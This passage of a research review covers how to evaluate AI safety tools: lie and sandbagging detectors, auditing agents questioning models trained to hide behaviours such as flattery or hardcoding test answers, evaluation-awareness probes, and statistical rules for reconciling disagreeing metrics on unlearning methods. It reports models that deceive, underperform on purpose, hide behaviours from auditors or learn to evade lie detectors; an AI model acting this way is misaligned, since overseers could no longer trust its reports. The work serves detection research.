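Text-based detectors have the same weakness. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. On the types of lie in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types it leveled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely above prompting alone, and more varied training data didn't help. Training on false denials of one ability helped the models detect false denials of another, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The detectors seem to have learned the surface form of each setting. A much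 larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no fine-tuning.

The worst drop came from changing which models supplied the text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained classifiers on text embeddings (numerical summaries of text) to catch models that underperform on purpose. The classifiers caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive answers came from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same model, because they had learned to recognize which model wrote the answer.

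EleutherAI's own contest entry combined evidence from text and activations. Its text-only detector averaged 0.926 across the six columns. Adding a single linear probe and the suspect model's judgment of its own answer, read from its output probabilities, raised the average to 0.945. The team trusted the probe in few situations, so it used the probe only when the transcript contained tool calls and the judge had found no factual claim to check.

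### From a tool's score to an auditor's success

Detecting a lie is usually one step in a longer investigation, and a tool that scores well alone may add little to it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured this with 56 models, each trained to have, and not confess, one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or inventing citations. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behavior. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The team then gave the agent one extra tool at a time.

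The most useful tools worked through text. One has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, where it may reveal things it hides as an assistant. Success rose to 58.0% when a helper model wrote many varied inputs for this tool. The white-box tools, which read or change activations, did less well overall. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents describing the behavior, with the milder of two kinds of training against confession, but lowered it by three to four points on models with the stronger kind.

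Hollinsworth and colleagues cite this as a case where white-box methods failed to help an auditing agent. Those methods were steering vectors, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles (models trained to describe activations in words). None was a deception probe, so the result doesn't directly conflict with the probes' high AUROCs.

Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons for what they call the tool-to-agent gap, the difference between a tool's own score and its value to the investigating agent. First, the agent may hardly use the tool. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Second, a noisy tool can draw the agent away from a better line of questioning. Steering models toward honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. Third, the agent may see the right evidence without forming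 the right hypothesis. One model's hidden behavior was to write code that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

These losses multiply. Suppose a tool gives useful evidence 90% of the time, the agent uses it in a third of its runs, and the agent draws the right conclusion from half of the useful results. The tool then leads to the answer in 0.9 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 15% of runs, and the agent would have solved some of those anyway. A better tool can improve only the first factor. The helper model that made text completion so effective mainly improved the second factor, by generating many inputs so that the agent didn't have to.

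These problems can also occur with behavioral evidence. Summaries of the model's behavior from Petri, an automated text-based auditor, lowered the agent's success rate to 30.9% because the agent pursued leads from the summaries and neglected its own questions. Results also depend on the model being audited. *How to train your model organism* (2026) scored tools by how much their raw output revealed about a planted bias and by how well an auditing agent did with them. How well a model organism met the paper's validation criteria predicted both scores, so a ranking of tools on one set of organisms may not hold on another.

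A deception probe is also limited to classifying answers to questions that someone has thought to ask. In the hidden-goal tests, the researchers knew each model organism's goal and asked about it directly. An auditor who didn't know the goal would have to ask about each one on a list of candidates. If the list had 200 goals, one of them real, a probe that detects 94% of false denials at a 2% false positive rate would probably flag the real goal and about four others. That would narrow the search considerably, provided the real goal is on the list.

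## Checking whether a disagreement is real

Comparisons of safety methods often cover only a handful of methods, each run once or a few times. When two metrics rank them differently, the disagreement may be due entirely to chance, a near-tie or an unstated setting. Researchers can rule out these explanations with arithmetic on scores they already have, before starting new runs and interventions.

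### Chance

If two metrics are unrelated, every ordering of the methods on the second metric is equally likely, whatever their order on the first. Five methods make ten pairs and have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orderings, which divide up like this:

| Reversed pairs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −1 |
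| Orderings | 1 | 4 | 9 | 15 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 15 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

Membership inference and CKA gave a tau of −0.4 for five image-unlearning methods. If two metrics are unrelated, all 120 orderings of five methods are equally likely, and 29 of them (24%) give a tau of −0.4 or lower. Only 5 (4%) give −0.8 or lower, so two metrics must reverse at least nine of the ten pairs of methods to pass the usual 5% test. The researcher must also have predicted a negative tau for those two metrics in advance. Someone who tries ten independent pairs of unrelated metrics has a 35% chance of finding at least one tau of −0.8 or lower.

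Comparing more methods quickly reduces the chance that a strong disagreement is a coincidence. With ten methods, unrelated metrics give a tau of −0.4 or lower about 5% of the time, and with twenty, less than 1%. This helps only if the added methods are different from each other. Five variants of gradient ascent will tend to get similar scores on both metrics and so add little evidence.

More seeds help determine whether the metrics really rank a particular pair of methods differently, though they don't change the 120 orderings. The pairwise result matters more to someone choosing between two methods. Suppose both metrics truly favor method A over method B, each by one standard deviation of the noise between runs. If the noise is normal and independent, comparing one run of each method gives a false reversal 36% of the time. Averaging five runs of each reduces that to 11%, and averaging ten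 reduces it to 2.5%.

Kendiukhov tried two checks on rankings of gene-network methods. The first compared real reversals with chance. Changing which candidate gene links were scored reversed 16.3% of method pairs, while shuffling the scores among methods reversed half on average, so the real rankings were unstable but far from random. The second check flags any pair of methods whose score gap is smaller than the shifts seen under other test conditions. It caught 64% of the reversals, but only 24% of the pairs it flagged reversed, so it is better for deciding which methods to rerun than for drawing conclusions.

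Noise can also make two metrics that agree look unrelated. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, studies whether offline tests of AI products predict results with real users, and gives the size of the effect:

observed R² = κ₁ × κ₂ × true R²

Noise in either metric lowers the measured R², the squared correlation between the two. If real differences account for 80% of one metric's variance and 50% of the other's, a true R² of 0.6 shows up as 0.24. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the noise variance, but the correction needs a lot of data. In simulations with 200 product changes, a true R² of 0.5, and as much noise as signal, the corrected estimate still had a typical error of 0.17. For a handful of methods, repeating the runs is a better remedy.

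### Ties, floors and ceilings

A tiny difference can produce a large tau when most methods tie. Of the same five image-unlearning methods, four have a forget accuracy of exactly 0.00%, and POUR-D has 0.02%, which is one image out of 5,000. POUR-D also has the highest CKA. Forget accuracy therefore distinguishes only the four pairs that include POUR-D, and CKA reverses all of them:

tau-b = (0 − 4) / √(4 × 10) = −0.63

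The whole result comes from a difference of one image. If the researcher counts that difference as a tie, no ranking by forget accuracy is left to compare. The safest practice is to decide how large a difference must be to count before looking at the results, and to report how many pairs meet that threshold. In the comparison that gave a tau of −0.4, one of the seven reversals is between POUR-D and POUR-P, which differ by only 0.2 points on membership inference and 0.003 on CKA. Dropping that pair changes tau to −0.33.

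Floors and ceilings need a harder test, because methods that all score 0% or 100% may still differ. They also limit how strongly two scores can correlate across individual cases. If one score is positive in only a share p of cases and zero in the rest, its Spearman correlation with a continuous score is

ρ = √(3p(1 − p)) × (2 × AUROC − 1)

When p is 5%, even a perfect detector has a correlation of only 0.38. AUROC has no such limit, so it is the better statistic to report for rare behavior. Rarity can also lower measures of agreement between judges. In a 2026 audit of a probe for whether a model thinks someone is monitoring it, two judges agreed on about 99% of outputs, yet their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was zero. Almost no output showed the behavior, so the judges would have agreed about as often by chance.

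### Conventions

Two papers can report the same internal metric but treat opposite scores as good. Yong and colleagues compare an unlearned network with retrained ones and treat a higher CKA as better, while *Erase at the Core* (2026) compares it with the original network and treats a lower CKA as better. In the second comparison, a retrained ImageNet network scores 78.65 out of 100, and a method can get a better (lower) score just by scrambling the features. The same results also include the information difference index, where the best score is the retrained network's. A method could therefore improve its CKA score by moving away from the retrained network and do worse on the index for the same reason. Kim and colleagues plot similarity to both the original and retrained networks and expect a successful method to end up closer to the retrained one, which makes this problem easier to spot.

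The choice of distance measure is another convention. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) tested similarity measures on speech, where phoneticians already know how vowels should be arranged. Phoneticians plot each vowel on a plane using two resonances of the vocal tract. Khaous and Wisniewski compared that arrangement with the one inside each of 27 representations, using CKA, representational similarity analysis (RSA) and Procrustes analysis. RSA correlates the distances between items in one system with the distances in the other. Procrustes analysis rotates one set of points onto the other and measures the remaining gap.

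The three measures ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, partly because they all placed untrained networks at the bottom. Among the 16 trained and spectral representations, on English alone, the correlations fell to between 0.64 and 0.86.

The team then tested whether RSA and CKA change differently as the number of vowel categories grows. Switching RSA from Euclidean to cosine distance changed the answer in four of five configurations. A clear difference appeared in two and disappeared in the other two. CKA has no distance to choose, so only RSA changed. A researcher who reported only one distance could have reached either conclusion, depending on which distance they used.

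The choice of distance hardly affected the ranking of the 16 representations (the two versions correlated at 0.93), but it changed the ranking of the 15 languages considerably (0.43). The choice of vowels mattered even more. Between two random sets of five vowel categories, the measured gap between a pretrained model and a simple spectral baseline differed by 0.146 on average, although the gap was only about 0.055. The two sets' rankings of the representations correlated at just 0.31, compared with 0.92 for sets of 20 categories. These figures are for vowels, but internal metrics for safety methods also depend on which examples are used. Rerunning the comparison with other forget-set examples, layers and distances takes little compute, because the networks don't need retraining. A reversal that appears under only one combination of settings isn't a good reason to change methods.

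### Averages and individual cases

Two metrics can agree on averages but disagree about individual cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied whether models detect that they are being tested. Its internal metric is a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. For the behavioral metric, GPT-5.4 rated how clearly a model's text showed this awareness, from 0 to 3.

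After supervised fine-tuning of two Olmo 3 models, the probe separated test prompts from ordinary chats better, and the share of outputs rated above 0 rose from 0.5% to 3.7% in the smaller model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the larger one. But the two metrics barely correlated on individual prompts. Across all layers of six models, the correlation stayed below 0.19 in absolute value. Fine-tuning may have strengthened both signals separately. If so, either metric could track the change between training stages, but researchers could not use the probe to identify which outputs mention the test.

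Two features of the data make the low correlation less striking. First, all 1,000 prompts came from MASK, a test of honesty, so the probe had to rank test prompts against one another, which is harder than separating them from chats. Second, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs were rated 0, which limits how high the correlation can be. In Qwen3-32B, which had the highest correlation, 5.3% of outputs were rated above 0. If each output is counted separately, the formula for rare behavior gives a maximum correlation of 0.39, and the observed correlation of 0.188 is equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.74.

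That AUROC overstates the probe's performance because it comes from the best of many layers. Random directions in the same model, also measured at their best layer, reached a correlation of 0.134, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.67. In four of the six models, the probe's highest correlation was below the random baseline. The disagreement on individual prompts therefore seems real, even though the raw correlation exaggerates it.

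### A test from medicine

Someone choosing a method needs to know whether methods that improve the internal metric also improve the outcome. Medical researchers have the same problem with surrogate endpoints, such as tumor shrinkage, which stand in for outcomes that take longer to observe, such as survival. A surrogate endpoint may predict which patients will live longer but poorly predict which drugs will help them do so.

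In *Informed decision‐making*, Weir and Taylor (2022) trace the formal tests for surrogates to a 1989 paper by Prentice. Prentice wanted any valid test of a treatment's effect on the surrogate to be a valid test of its effect on the true outcome. His main condition is that, once the surrogate is known, the treatment a patient received adds no information about the outcome. A single trial rarely has enough data to verify this. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* adds that the condition can hold without a causal link between the two effects, because the model omits common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. The worst case is the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but harms patients.

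Buyse, Molenberghs and others later used data from many trials to distinguish two measures. Individual-level R² measures how well the surrogate predicts the outcome across patients. Trial-level R² measures how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome across trials. Britain's health-assessment agency, NICE, warns that an association across patients is not enough, especially if it comes from one trial.

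For safety methods, each method takes the place of a trial. Let Δmᵢ be the change in the internal metric that method i produces, compared with the original model, and let Δyᵢ be the change in the outcome that matters, such as the share of attacks that succeed. The internal metric is useful for choosing methods if Δm predicts Δy across comparable methods:

R² for methods = correlation(Δm, Δy)²

A probe's AUROC on prompts is closer to the individual-level measure. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) similarly warns doctors that a model can predict a disease very well without being a valid surrogate for a treatment's effect on it.

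Schultzberg proves that neither kind of validity implies the other. For example, suppose that under every defense, a probe's score fully accounts for which prompts get harmful answers, but higher scores mean more harm under half of the defenses and less harm under the other half. Knowing that a new defense lowers the score then doesn't help predict whether it reduces harm. Conversely, every defense might improve the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, even if the two are unrelated from prompt to prompt.

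Few comparisons of safety methods include enough methods to meet medical standards for surrogate measures. IQWiG, Germany's health-assessment institute, considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its correlation with the outcome is at least 0.85. A comparison of five methods would need a measured correlation of about 0.99 to meet that standard, and a comparison of thirteen would need about 0.95.

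Combining different kinds of methods to get a larger sample can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any one kind. Schultzberg constructs two classes of product changes in which the test predicts nothing (R² is 0 in each), but combining them gives an R² of 0.81 because the class averages differ. The same could happen if researchers pooled unlearning methods that act on outputs with methods that act on features. A relationship that holds in one setting may also fail in another. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) makes this point about groups of patients, and it also applies to a new model or a new kind of attack.

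A judge's errors can reverse the apparent effect of a method if they are more common on one method's outputs. In Schultzberg's example, a change raises the true pass rate by 2 points, to 65%. The judge normally recognizes 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones, but it recognizes only 87% of the good answers from the changed system. The measured pass rate therefore falls by 0.25 points. Adding test questions would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error. Researchers can detect the problem by having people label a sample of outputs from every method and comparing the judge's accuracy across methods.

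Accurate measurement doesn't guarantee a useful surrogate either. Schultzberg compared an AI judge's ratings of how informative headlines were with the clicks those headlines got in 183 experiments. Both measurements were fairly reliable, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. The judge was rating clarity, which evidently didn't predict clicks.

### Causal controls

A probe can score well by detecting something incidental in the text. The monitoring probe in the 2026 audit had an AUROC of 1.00. When the auditor deleted the one tag in the prompt that marked the user as free-tier, AUROC fell to 0.50. Deleting a random stretch of text of the same length lowered it only to 0.88. The probe had apparently learned to recognize the tag, so a disagreement between it and a behavioral metric would give no evidence about whether the model believed it was being monitored.

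The next control is to steer the model along the probe's direction and compare the effect with that of random directions at the same strength. Any strong steering can change a model's outputs, so a change is evidence about the probe's direction only if it exceeds what random directions produce. In the audit, the monitoring direction did no better than random ones, but the auditor rightly called this result inconclusive because the behavior almost never occurred at any steering strength.

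A positive control shows that the procedure can detect a real effect. The auditor ran the same tests on a direction already known to affect refusals. Deleting it reduced the refusal rate from 0.79 to 0.47, while deleting a random direction changed the rate by only 0.02. The subtraction test was less convincing, because subtracting the refusal direction changed the rate by 0.18 and subtracting an unrelated, perpendicular direction changed it by 0.17. Adding, subtracting and deleting a direction are separate tests. The sign of the effect also needs checking, since some directions that detect a concept suppress it.

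A lie detector that keeps working on new lies doesn't have to pass the steering test. A direction can also steer a model and still be a poor detector. In the study by Heidari and colleagues, the probe hardly predicted which outputs would show awareness of a test, but steering with its direction raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points on the 3-point scale. Causal tests are essential when researchers claim that a method works by changing what the probe measures.

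Interventions can themselves favor the wrong candidate. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined scores for circuits, the small sets of connections that researchers think produce a behavior. To score a circuit, researchers keep its connections, replace the signals on all the others, and measure how closely the outputs match those of the intact model. The replacements may be signals from another prompt, average signals or zeros. They compared these scores with a fixed behavioral measure of how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on new prompts (or, for one task, a correct answer).

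On four tasks in pretrained language models, four automated search methods produced many circuits of equal size. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the score ranked the behaviorally worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. The losses were mostly small, averaging one or two percentage points. Some of these reversals may be noise, because the score and the standard each used only 100 prompts.

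Other replacements led to much worse choices. In a separate test, the team made variants of a published circuit for comparing years by swapping some of its connections for others outside it. The score ranked the worse version higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts and in 53.4% when they were zeros. With zeros, the average loss was 25.5 points. Changing the scoring formula didn't reliably help. Among the circuits that the search methods found, three different formulas all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

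Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the changed context, in which the remaining connections receive unusual inputs that some circuits handle better than others. To test this, they selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, restoring some set of signals reversed the preference, and the reversal held on new prompts. They tried up to 50 sets per case, so the search had many chances to succeed, but 60 cases needed only about 5% of the eligible groups of signals. A team that ranks safety methods with an intervention test should therefore repeat the test with another kind of replacement.

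### Training on the metric

A good internal score is weak evidence for a method that trains the model to get that score. A metric that measures how far activations on forget-set text have moved will favor RMU, for example, because RMU trains the model to move them. The POUR methods, which target an image classifier's features, had the highest forget-set CKA of the five working methods, but networks unlearned with POUR-D relearned the forgotten class sooner than those unlearned with SSD.

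The problem is more serious if a model can learn to evade the metric. Training a model to get low scores from a lie detector could teach it to be honest or to lie in ways the detector misses, and the score would fall either way. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, try to limit this risk by using the detector only to label training data. Answers the detector flags as suspicious go to a more reliable reviewer, and the model trains on the resulting preferences. A penalty also discourages large changes in the model's answers.

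The dataset marks which answers are deceptive, independently of the detector, so the team could check the result. With the detector set to catch 99% of deceptive answers, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. Detectors trained on other datasets still caught deception but flagged many more honest answers. For one Qwen model, the false positive rate rose from 1.9% to at least 43%. Without independent labels, a developer would struggle to tell whether a model was lying less or hiding its lies better, or whether a rise in flagged answers came from more lying or more false alarms.

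Choosing the best of many settings is a weaker form of training on the metric. If ten settings are equally good and differ only by noise, the best one will score about 1.5 standard deviations above their true average. Khaous and Wisniewski found this effect when they compared the best layer of each deep network with single-layer baselines. The extra choice accounted for 46% of the networks' apparent lead, and the lead did not hold in any of the 32 comparisons when the team matched the layers by depth. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of examples and reporting the score on another.

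A metric can also stop working after a team begins to rely on it. If a developer runs the expensive full test only on methods with doubtful internal scores, it will never learn how the methods with good scores perform. Schultzberg recommends running the full test on a random share of the accepted changes too, so the team can notice when the metric no longer predicts the outcome.

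## Rules for choosing a method when metrics disagree

If the metrics still disagree after these checks, the developer still has to choose a method. The table below shows how much that choice depends on the rule, using the five image-unlearning methods that kept their classifier working in Yong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. It lists each method's membership inference score (counting lower as better), forget-set CKA and accuracy on the retain set, with ranks in parentheses. The last four columns apply rules explained below.

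| Method | Membership inference | Forget-set CKA | Retain accuracy | Mean | Harmonic mean | Rank sum | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POUR-P | 10.8% (3) | 0.627 (2) | 98.36% (2) | 0.834 | 0.804 | 7 | 3 |
| SSD | 4.9% (2) | 0.603 (3) | 97.39% (4) | 0.843 | 0.803 | 9 | 4 |
| POUR-D | 11.0% (4) | 0.630 (1) | 96.90% (5) | 0.830 | 0.802 | 10 | 5 |
| Amnesiac | 4.2% (1) | 0.087 (5) | 97.87% (3) | 0.675 | 0.221 | 9 | 5 |
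| SCRUB | 40.2% (5) | 0.517 (4) | 98.98% (1) | 0.702 | 0.650 | 10 | 5 |

Each metric puts a different method first, and none of those three methods wins under any of the four rules.

### Adding up scores

A weighted mean multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

weighted mean of method i = w₁s₁(i) + w₂s₂(i) + w₃s₃(i)

The weights add up to 1, and sⱼ(i) is method i's score on metric j, expressed so that higher is better. Membership inference is therefore scored as 1 minus the attack's rate. With equal weights, SSD ranks first.

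Equal weights do not give the metrics equal influence, though. Retain accuracy varies by only 0.021 among the five methods, while CKA varies by 0.543, so retain accuracy hardly affects the result. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) point out in *What are the best systems?* that a metric on a much larger scale than the others can determine the whole ranking. A common remedy is to rescale each metric so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. POUR-P then ranks first with 0.838, ahead of SSD with 0.722. But rescaling also sets weights that nobody chose, since a gap of 2 points in retain accuracy now counts as much as a gap of 36 points in membership inference.

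Choosing the weights at least makes the trade-off visible. On the original scales, POUR-P overtakes SSD once retain accuracy has more than 3.6 times the weight of each other metric, and SCRUB takes the lead above 65 times. Amnesiac ranks first if membership inference has nearly all the weight, and POUR-D ranks first if CKA does. Each of the five methods ranks first under some set of weights, so a team that reports a weighted mean should also report how much the weights can change before a different method ranks first.

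The harmonic mean is harder on a single bad score:

harmonic mean of method i = n / (1/s₁(i) + … + 1/sₙ(i))

Wu and colleagues use the harmonic mean for their steering scores, and Dorna and colleagues use it to combine forgetting, privacy and general ability. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), which adopts the same scheme, replaces any score of zero with 10⁻¹² so that the formula stays defined. Among the five image methods, the harmonic mean cuts Amnesiac's score from 0.675 to 0.221 because Amnesiac has a low CKA. It also puts POUR-P first, but the top three methods are within 0.003 of one another, which is too close to base a choice on. *Open-MMUnlearning* advises against reading much into small differences between its combined scores, since each method's best version was chosen using the same data as the reported results.

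The harmonic mean can mislead because it treats a score near zero as a near-total failure, even on metrics where zero doesn't mean that. Amnesiac's CKA is only 0.087, yet the relearning test recovered nothing from its network. Rescaling each metric so that the worst method gets 0 makes the problem worse, because Amnesiac, SCRUB and POUR-D then all have a harmonic mean of 0. POUR-D gets 0 because its retain accuracy of 96.90% is the lowest among the methods.

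### Adding up ranks

Ranks avoid the problem of scale. The rank sum, also called the Borda count after an eighteenth-century voting scheme, adds a method's ranks r on all the metrics, and the lowest total wins:

rank sum of method i = r₁(i) + r₂(i) + r₃(i)

POUR-P wins with 7, but the size of each lead no longer matters. On membership inference, POUR-P's 0.2-point lead over POUR-D counts for one rank, the same as POUR-D's 29.2-point lead over SCRUB, even though noise could reverse the smaller lead.

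The worst-rank rule looks only at a method's lowest placing and chooses the method for which this is least bad:

worst rank of method i = max(r₁(i), r₂(i), r₃(i))

POUR-P wins again because it never ranks below third. This rule suits someone who wants to avoid a method with a serious weakness, but a method can rank last without having one. POUR-D and SCRUB both get a 5 for coming last on a metric, even though POUR-D is 2 points behind the leader on retain accuracy and SCRUB is 36 points behind on membership inference.

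A Kemeny ranking is the ordering of all the methods that contradicts the metrics as little as possible. If σ is a candidate ordering and σⱼ is metric j's ordering, it minimizes

total disagreement of σ = d(σ, σ₁) + d(σ, σ₂) + d(σ, σ₃)

where d counts the pairs that two orderings reverse. With five methods there are only 120 orderings to try. The best is POUR-P, Amnesiac, SSD, POUR-D, SCRUB, which contradicts 11 of the 30 pairwise comparisons (ten from each metric). With 20 methods there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and finding the best one is NP-hard in general. Colombo and colleagues consider the Kemeny ranking the ideal and use the rank sum as a fast approximation to it.

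The three metrics split two to one on every pair of these five methods, so any ordering must contradict at least one metric on each of the 10 pairs. Every ordering has more than 10 contradictions, because the majorities form a Condorcet cycle. Two of the three metrics rank Amnesiac above SSD, two rank SSD above SCRUB, and two rank SCRUB above Amnesiac. POUR-P is outside the cycle and beats each of the other four methods on two of the three metrics.

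POUR-P's overall lead depends on treating a lower membership inference rate as better. If the best rate is instead the one closest to the retrained network's 26.3%, SCRUB moves from last to first on that metric. SCRUB then has the lowest rank sum (6 to POUR-P's 7) and beats every rival on at least two metrics, although POUR-P still wins under the worst-rank rule. The rank sum and the Kemeny ranking give the same winner under either definition of the best rate, so choosing between them matters less here than settling that definition.

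### Rules that keep the metrics apart

One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of methods that no other method dominates. Dropping dominated methods doesn't require weighting the metrics, and it is safe as long as the metrics and their ideal values are right. In this example it eliminates nothing, because all five methods are on the front. POUR-D is there only because it leads POUR-P by 0.003 on CKA, and POUR-P beats it on the other two metrics. If a membership inference rate closer to the retrained network's is better, POUR-P dominates both SSD and Amnesiac, and three methods remain.

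A fixed priority order compares methods on the most important metric and uses the next one only to break ties:

A beats B if s₁(A) > s₁(B), or if s₁(A) = s₁(B) and s₂(A) > s₂(B), and so on

The rule picks Amnesiac if membership inference comes first, POUR-D if CKA comes first, and SCRUB if retain accuracy comes first. There are no exact ties, so the second and third metrics never affect the result. POUR-D wins on CKA by 0.003 even though POUR-P classifies 1.46 percentage points more of the retained images correctly.

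Counting small differences as ties could fix this, but it can also produce another circle. Suppose a team ranks methods by CKA, treats differences of up to 0.025 as ties, and breaks ties by membership inference. SSD then beats POUR-P, and POUR-P beats POUR-D, both on membership inference after tying on CKA. But POUR-D beats SSD on CKA, where their scores differ by 0.027. The team can avoid the circle by keeping only the methods within 0.025 of the highest CKA, POUR-D and POUR-P, and then picking POUR-P on membership inference. However, the winner can then depend on whether a losing method was included. Without POUR-D, POUR-P would have the highest CKA, SSD would be within 0.025 of it, and SSD would win on membership inference.

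The last rule sets a pass mark on one or more metrics and then ranks the methods that pass:

choose the method with the highest s₂ among those with s₁ ≥ t

If the pass mark t is a forget-set CKA of 0.777, the bottom of the retrained networks' interval, none of the five methods passes. Someone who has promised that a network will be indistinguishable from a retrained one would therefore need to retrain. If the choice is limited to the five methods, the pass mark has to be lower.

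A defensible pass mark is the original network's CKA of 0.580, because unlearning should at least bring a network closer to the retrained ones. SSD, POUR-P and POUR-D pass. Among the three, SSD has the lowest membership inference rate and POUR-P has the highest retain accuracy, so the choice depends on the tie-break. With membership inference as the tie-break, raising the pass mark from 0.60 to 0.61 changes the choice from SSD to POUR-P. A team that sets the pass mark after seeing the scores can therefore choose the winner. But whether a method passes depends only on its own score, which is an advantage over rules based on ranks.

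### Irrelevant alternatives and Arrow's theorem

Amnesiac and SSD tie with a rank sum of 9. Removing SCRUB, which isn't in contention, puts Amnesiac ahead, 7 to 8, even though nothing about Amnesiac or SSD has changed. SCRUB's CKA lies between theirs, so removing it lifts Amnesiac from fifth to fourth on that metric and leaves SSD third.

Adding methods can also change the winner. Suppose a paper includes three variants of SSD, each slightly worse than SSD on every metric but still ahead of the next method. The variants push POUR-P from third to sixth on membership inference and raise its rank sum to 10. SSD's rank sum stays at 9, so SSD wins. Comparisons of unlearning methods often include several variants of one approach, so this could easily happen by accident.

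In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. Put in terms of metrics, his theorem assumes at least three methods and a finite number of metrics, at least two. It concerns rules that accept every possible combination of rankings, ties included, and always return a complete and consistent ranking. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

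- Weak Pareto: if every metric ranks A strictly above B, so does the combined ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the combined order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders A and B.
- Non-dictatorship: no single metric always gets its way, meaning that the combined ranking puts A strictly above B whenever that metric does, whatever the others show.

Arrow's version of the second condition keeps the list of methods fixed and changes the rankings, so removing SCRUB does not quite test it. The rank sum fails that version too. If SCRUB's CKA fell below Amnesiac's, Amnesiac would lead SSD with a rank sum of 8 to 9, although the order of Amnesiac and SSD would be unchanged on every metric.

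Each of the earlier rules has a drawback. The rank sum, worst rank and Kemeny ranking all violate independence. For example, two of the three metrics put SCRUB above Amnesiac, but the Kemeny ranking puts Amnesiac higher because of where SSD and POUR-D rank. Without those two methods, SCRUB ranks above Amnesiac. Majority voting on each pair respects independence but can produce cycles. A fixed priority order respects independence and never produces cycles, but its first metric overrides the others. The Pareto front may leave some pairs unranked.

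The theorem does not apply to weighted means on fixed scales because they use the size of the scores as well as their order. Removing SCRUB leaves every other method's mean unchanged. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, warn that averaging has a different problem. A mean assumes that a point on one task is worth as much as a point on another, and improvements may be much easier to achieve on some tasks.

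Zhang and Hardt also measured how much irrelevant alternatives matter in practice. They studied eleven benchmarks that rank AI models by how often each one beats the others across tasks. In each benchmark, they searched for weaker models whose inclusion would change the order of the top fifth. On more than half of the benchmarks, they could move some top model by at least half of the possible distance. The more the tasks disagreed, the further the rankings could move (correlation 0.61). This makes a combined ranking a less promising way to settle a conflict between metrics, since it will be least stable when the conflict is greatest.

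Arrow's theorem, however, allows for every possible combination of rankings, and real metrics produce a limited range of them. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language models' answers in 57 school and professional subjects, scoring the models on accuracy, running time and length of output. In 51 of the subjects, there were three models where the first beat the second on most metrics, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. These cycles came from mixing different kinds of metric. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking every time when it combined three measures of accuracy, and 81% of the time when it combined one measure of accuracy with two of efficiency.

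They recommend reporting the majority ranking if it is consistent, and otherwise checking whether one model beats every other. If none does, they shortlist the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, then choose from that group based on the purpose of the evaluation. On 80 datasets from another collection, the first step worked for 40 and the second for 21 more, while 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist. For the five unlearning methods, the first step fails because the majority ranking contains a circle, and the second selects POUR-P.

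Adding similar metrics can also skew a majority vote, because each metric counts as one vote. Yong and colleagues report two further scores built on forget-set CKA. If both ranked the methods exactly as CKA does, adding them would give that ordering three votes out of five, and POUR-D would beat every other method. *Metritocracy* (2025), a study of how to shrink large benchmarks, looks for small subsets of metrics that still represent any sizable group of metrics that all rank the same method highly. Dorna and colleagues limit the effect more simply by first combining four membership inference attacks into one privacy score, so the four together count once.

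### When averaging is defensible

Averaging makes sense when several metrics are noisy measurements of the same property. If each of k metrics equals the true value plus an error of variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then

variance of the mean's error = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Averaging four metrics with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single metric's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging cuts it only to 70%, and adding more metrics can't bring it below 60%. Four membership inference attacks that all rely on a model's confidence probably share many of their errors, so averaging them helps less than averaging four independent metrics would.

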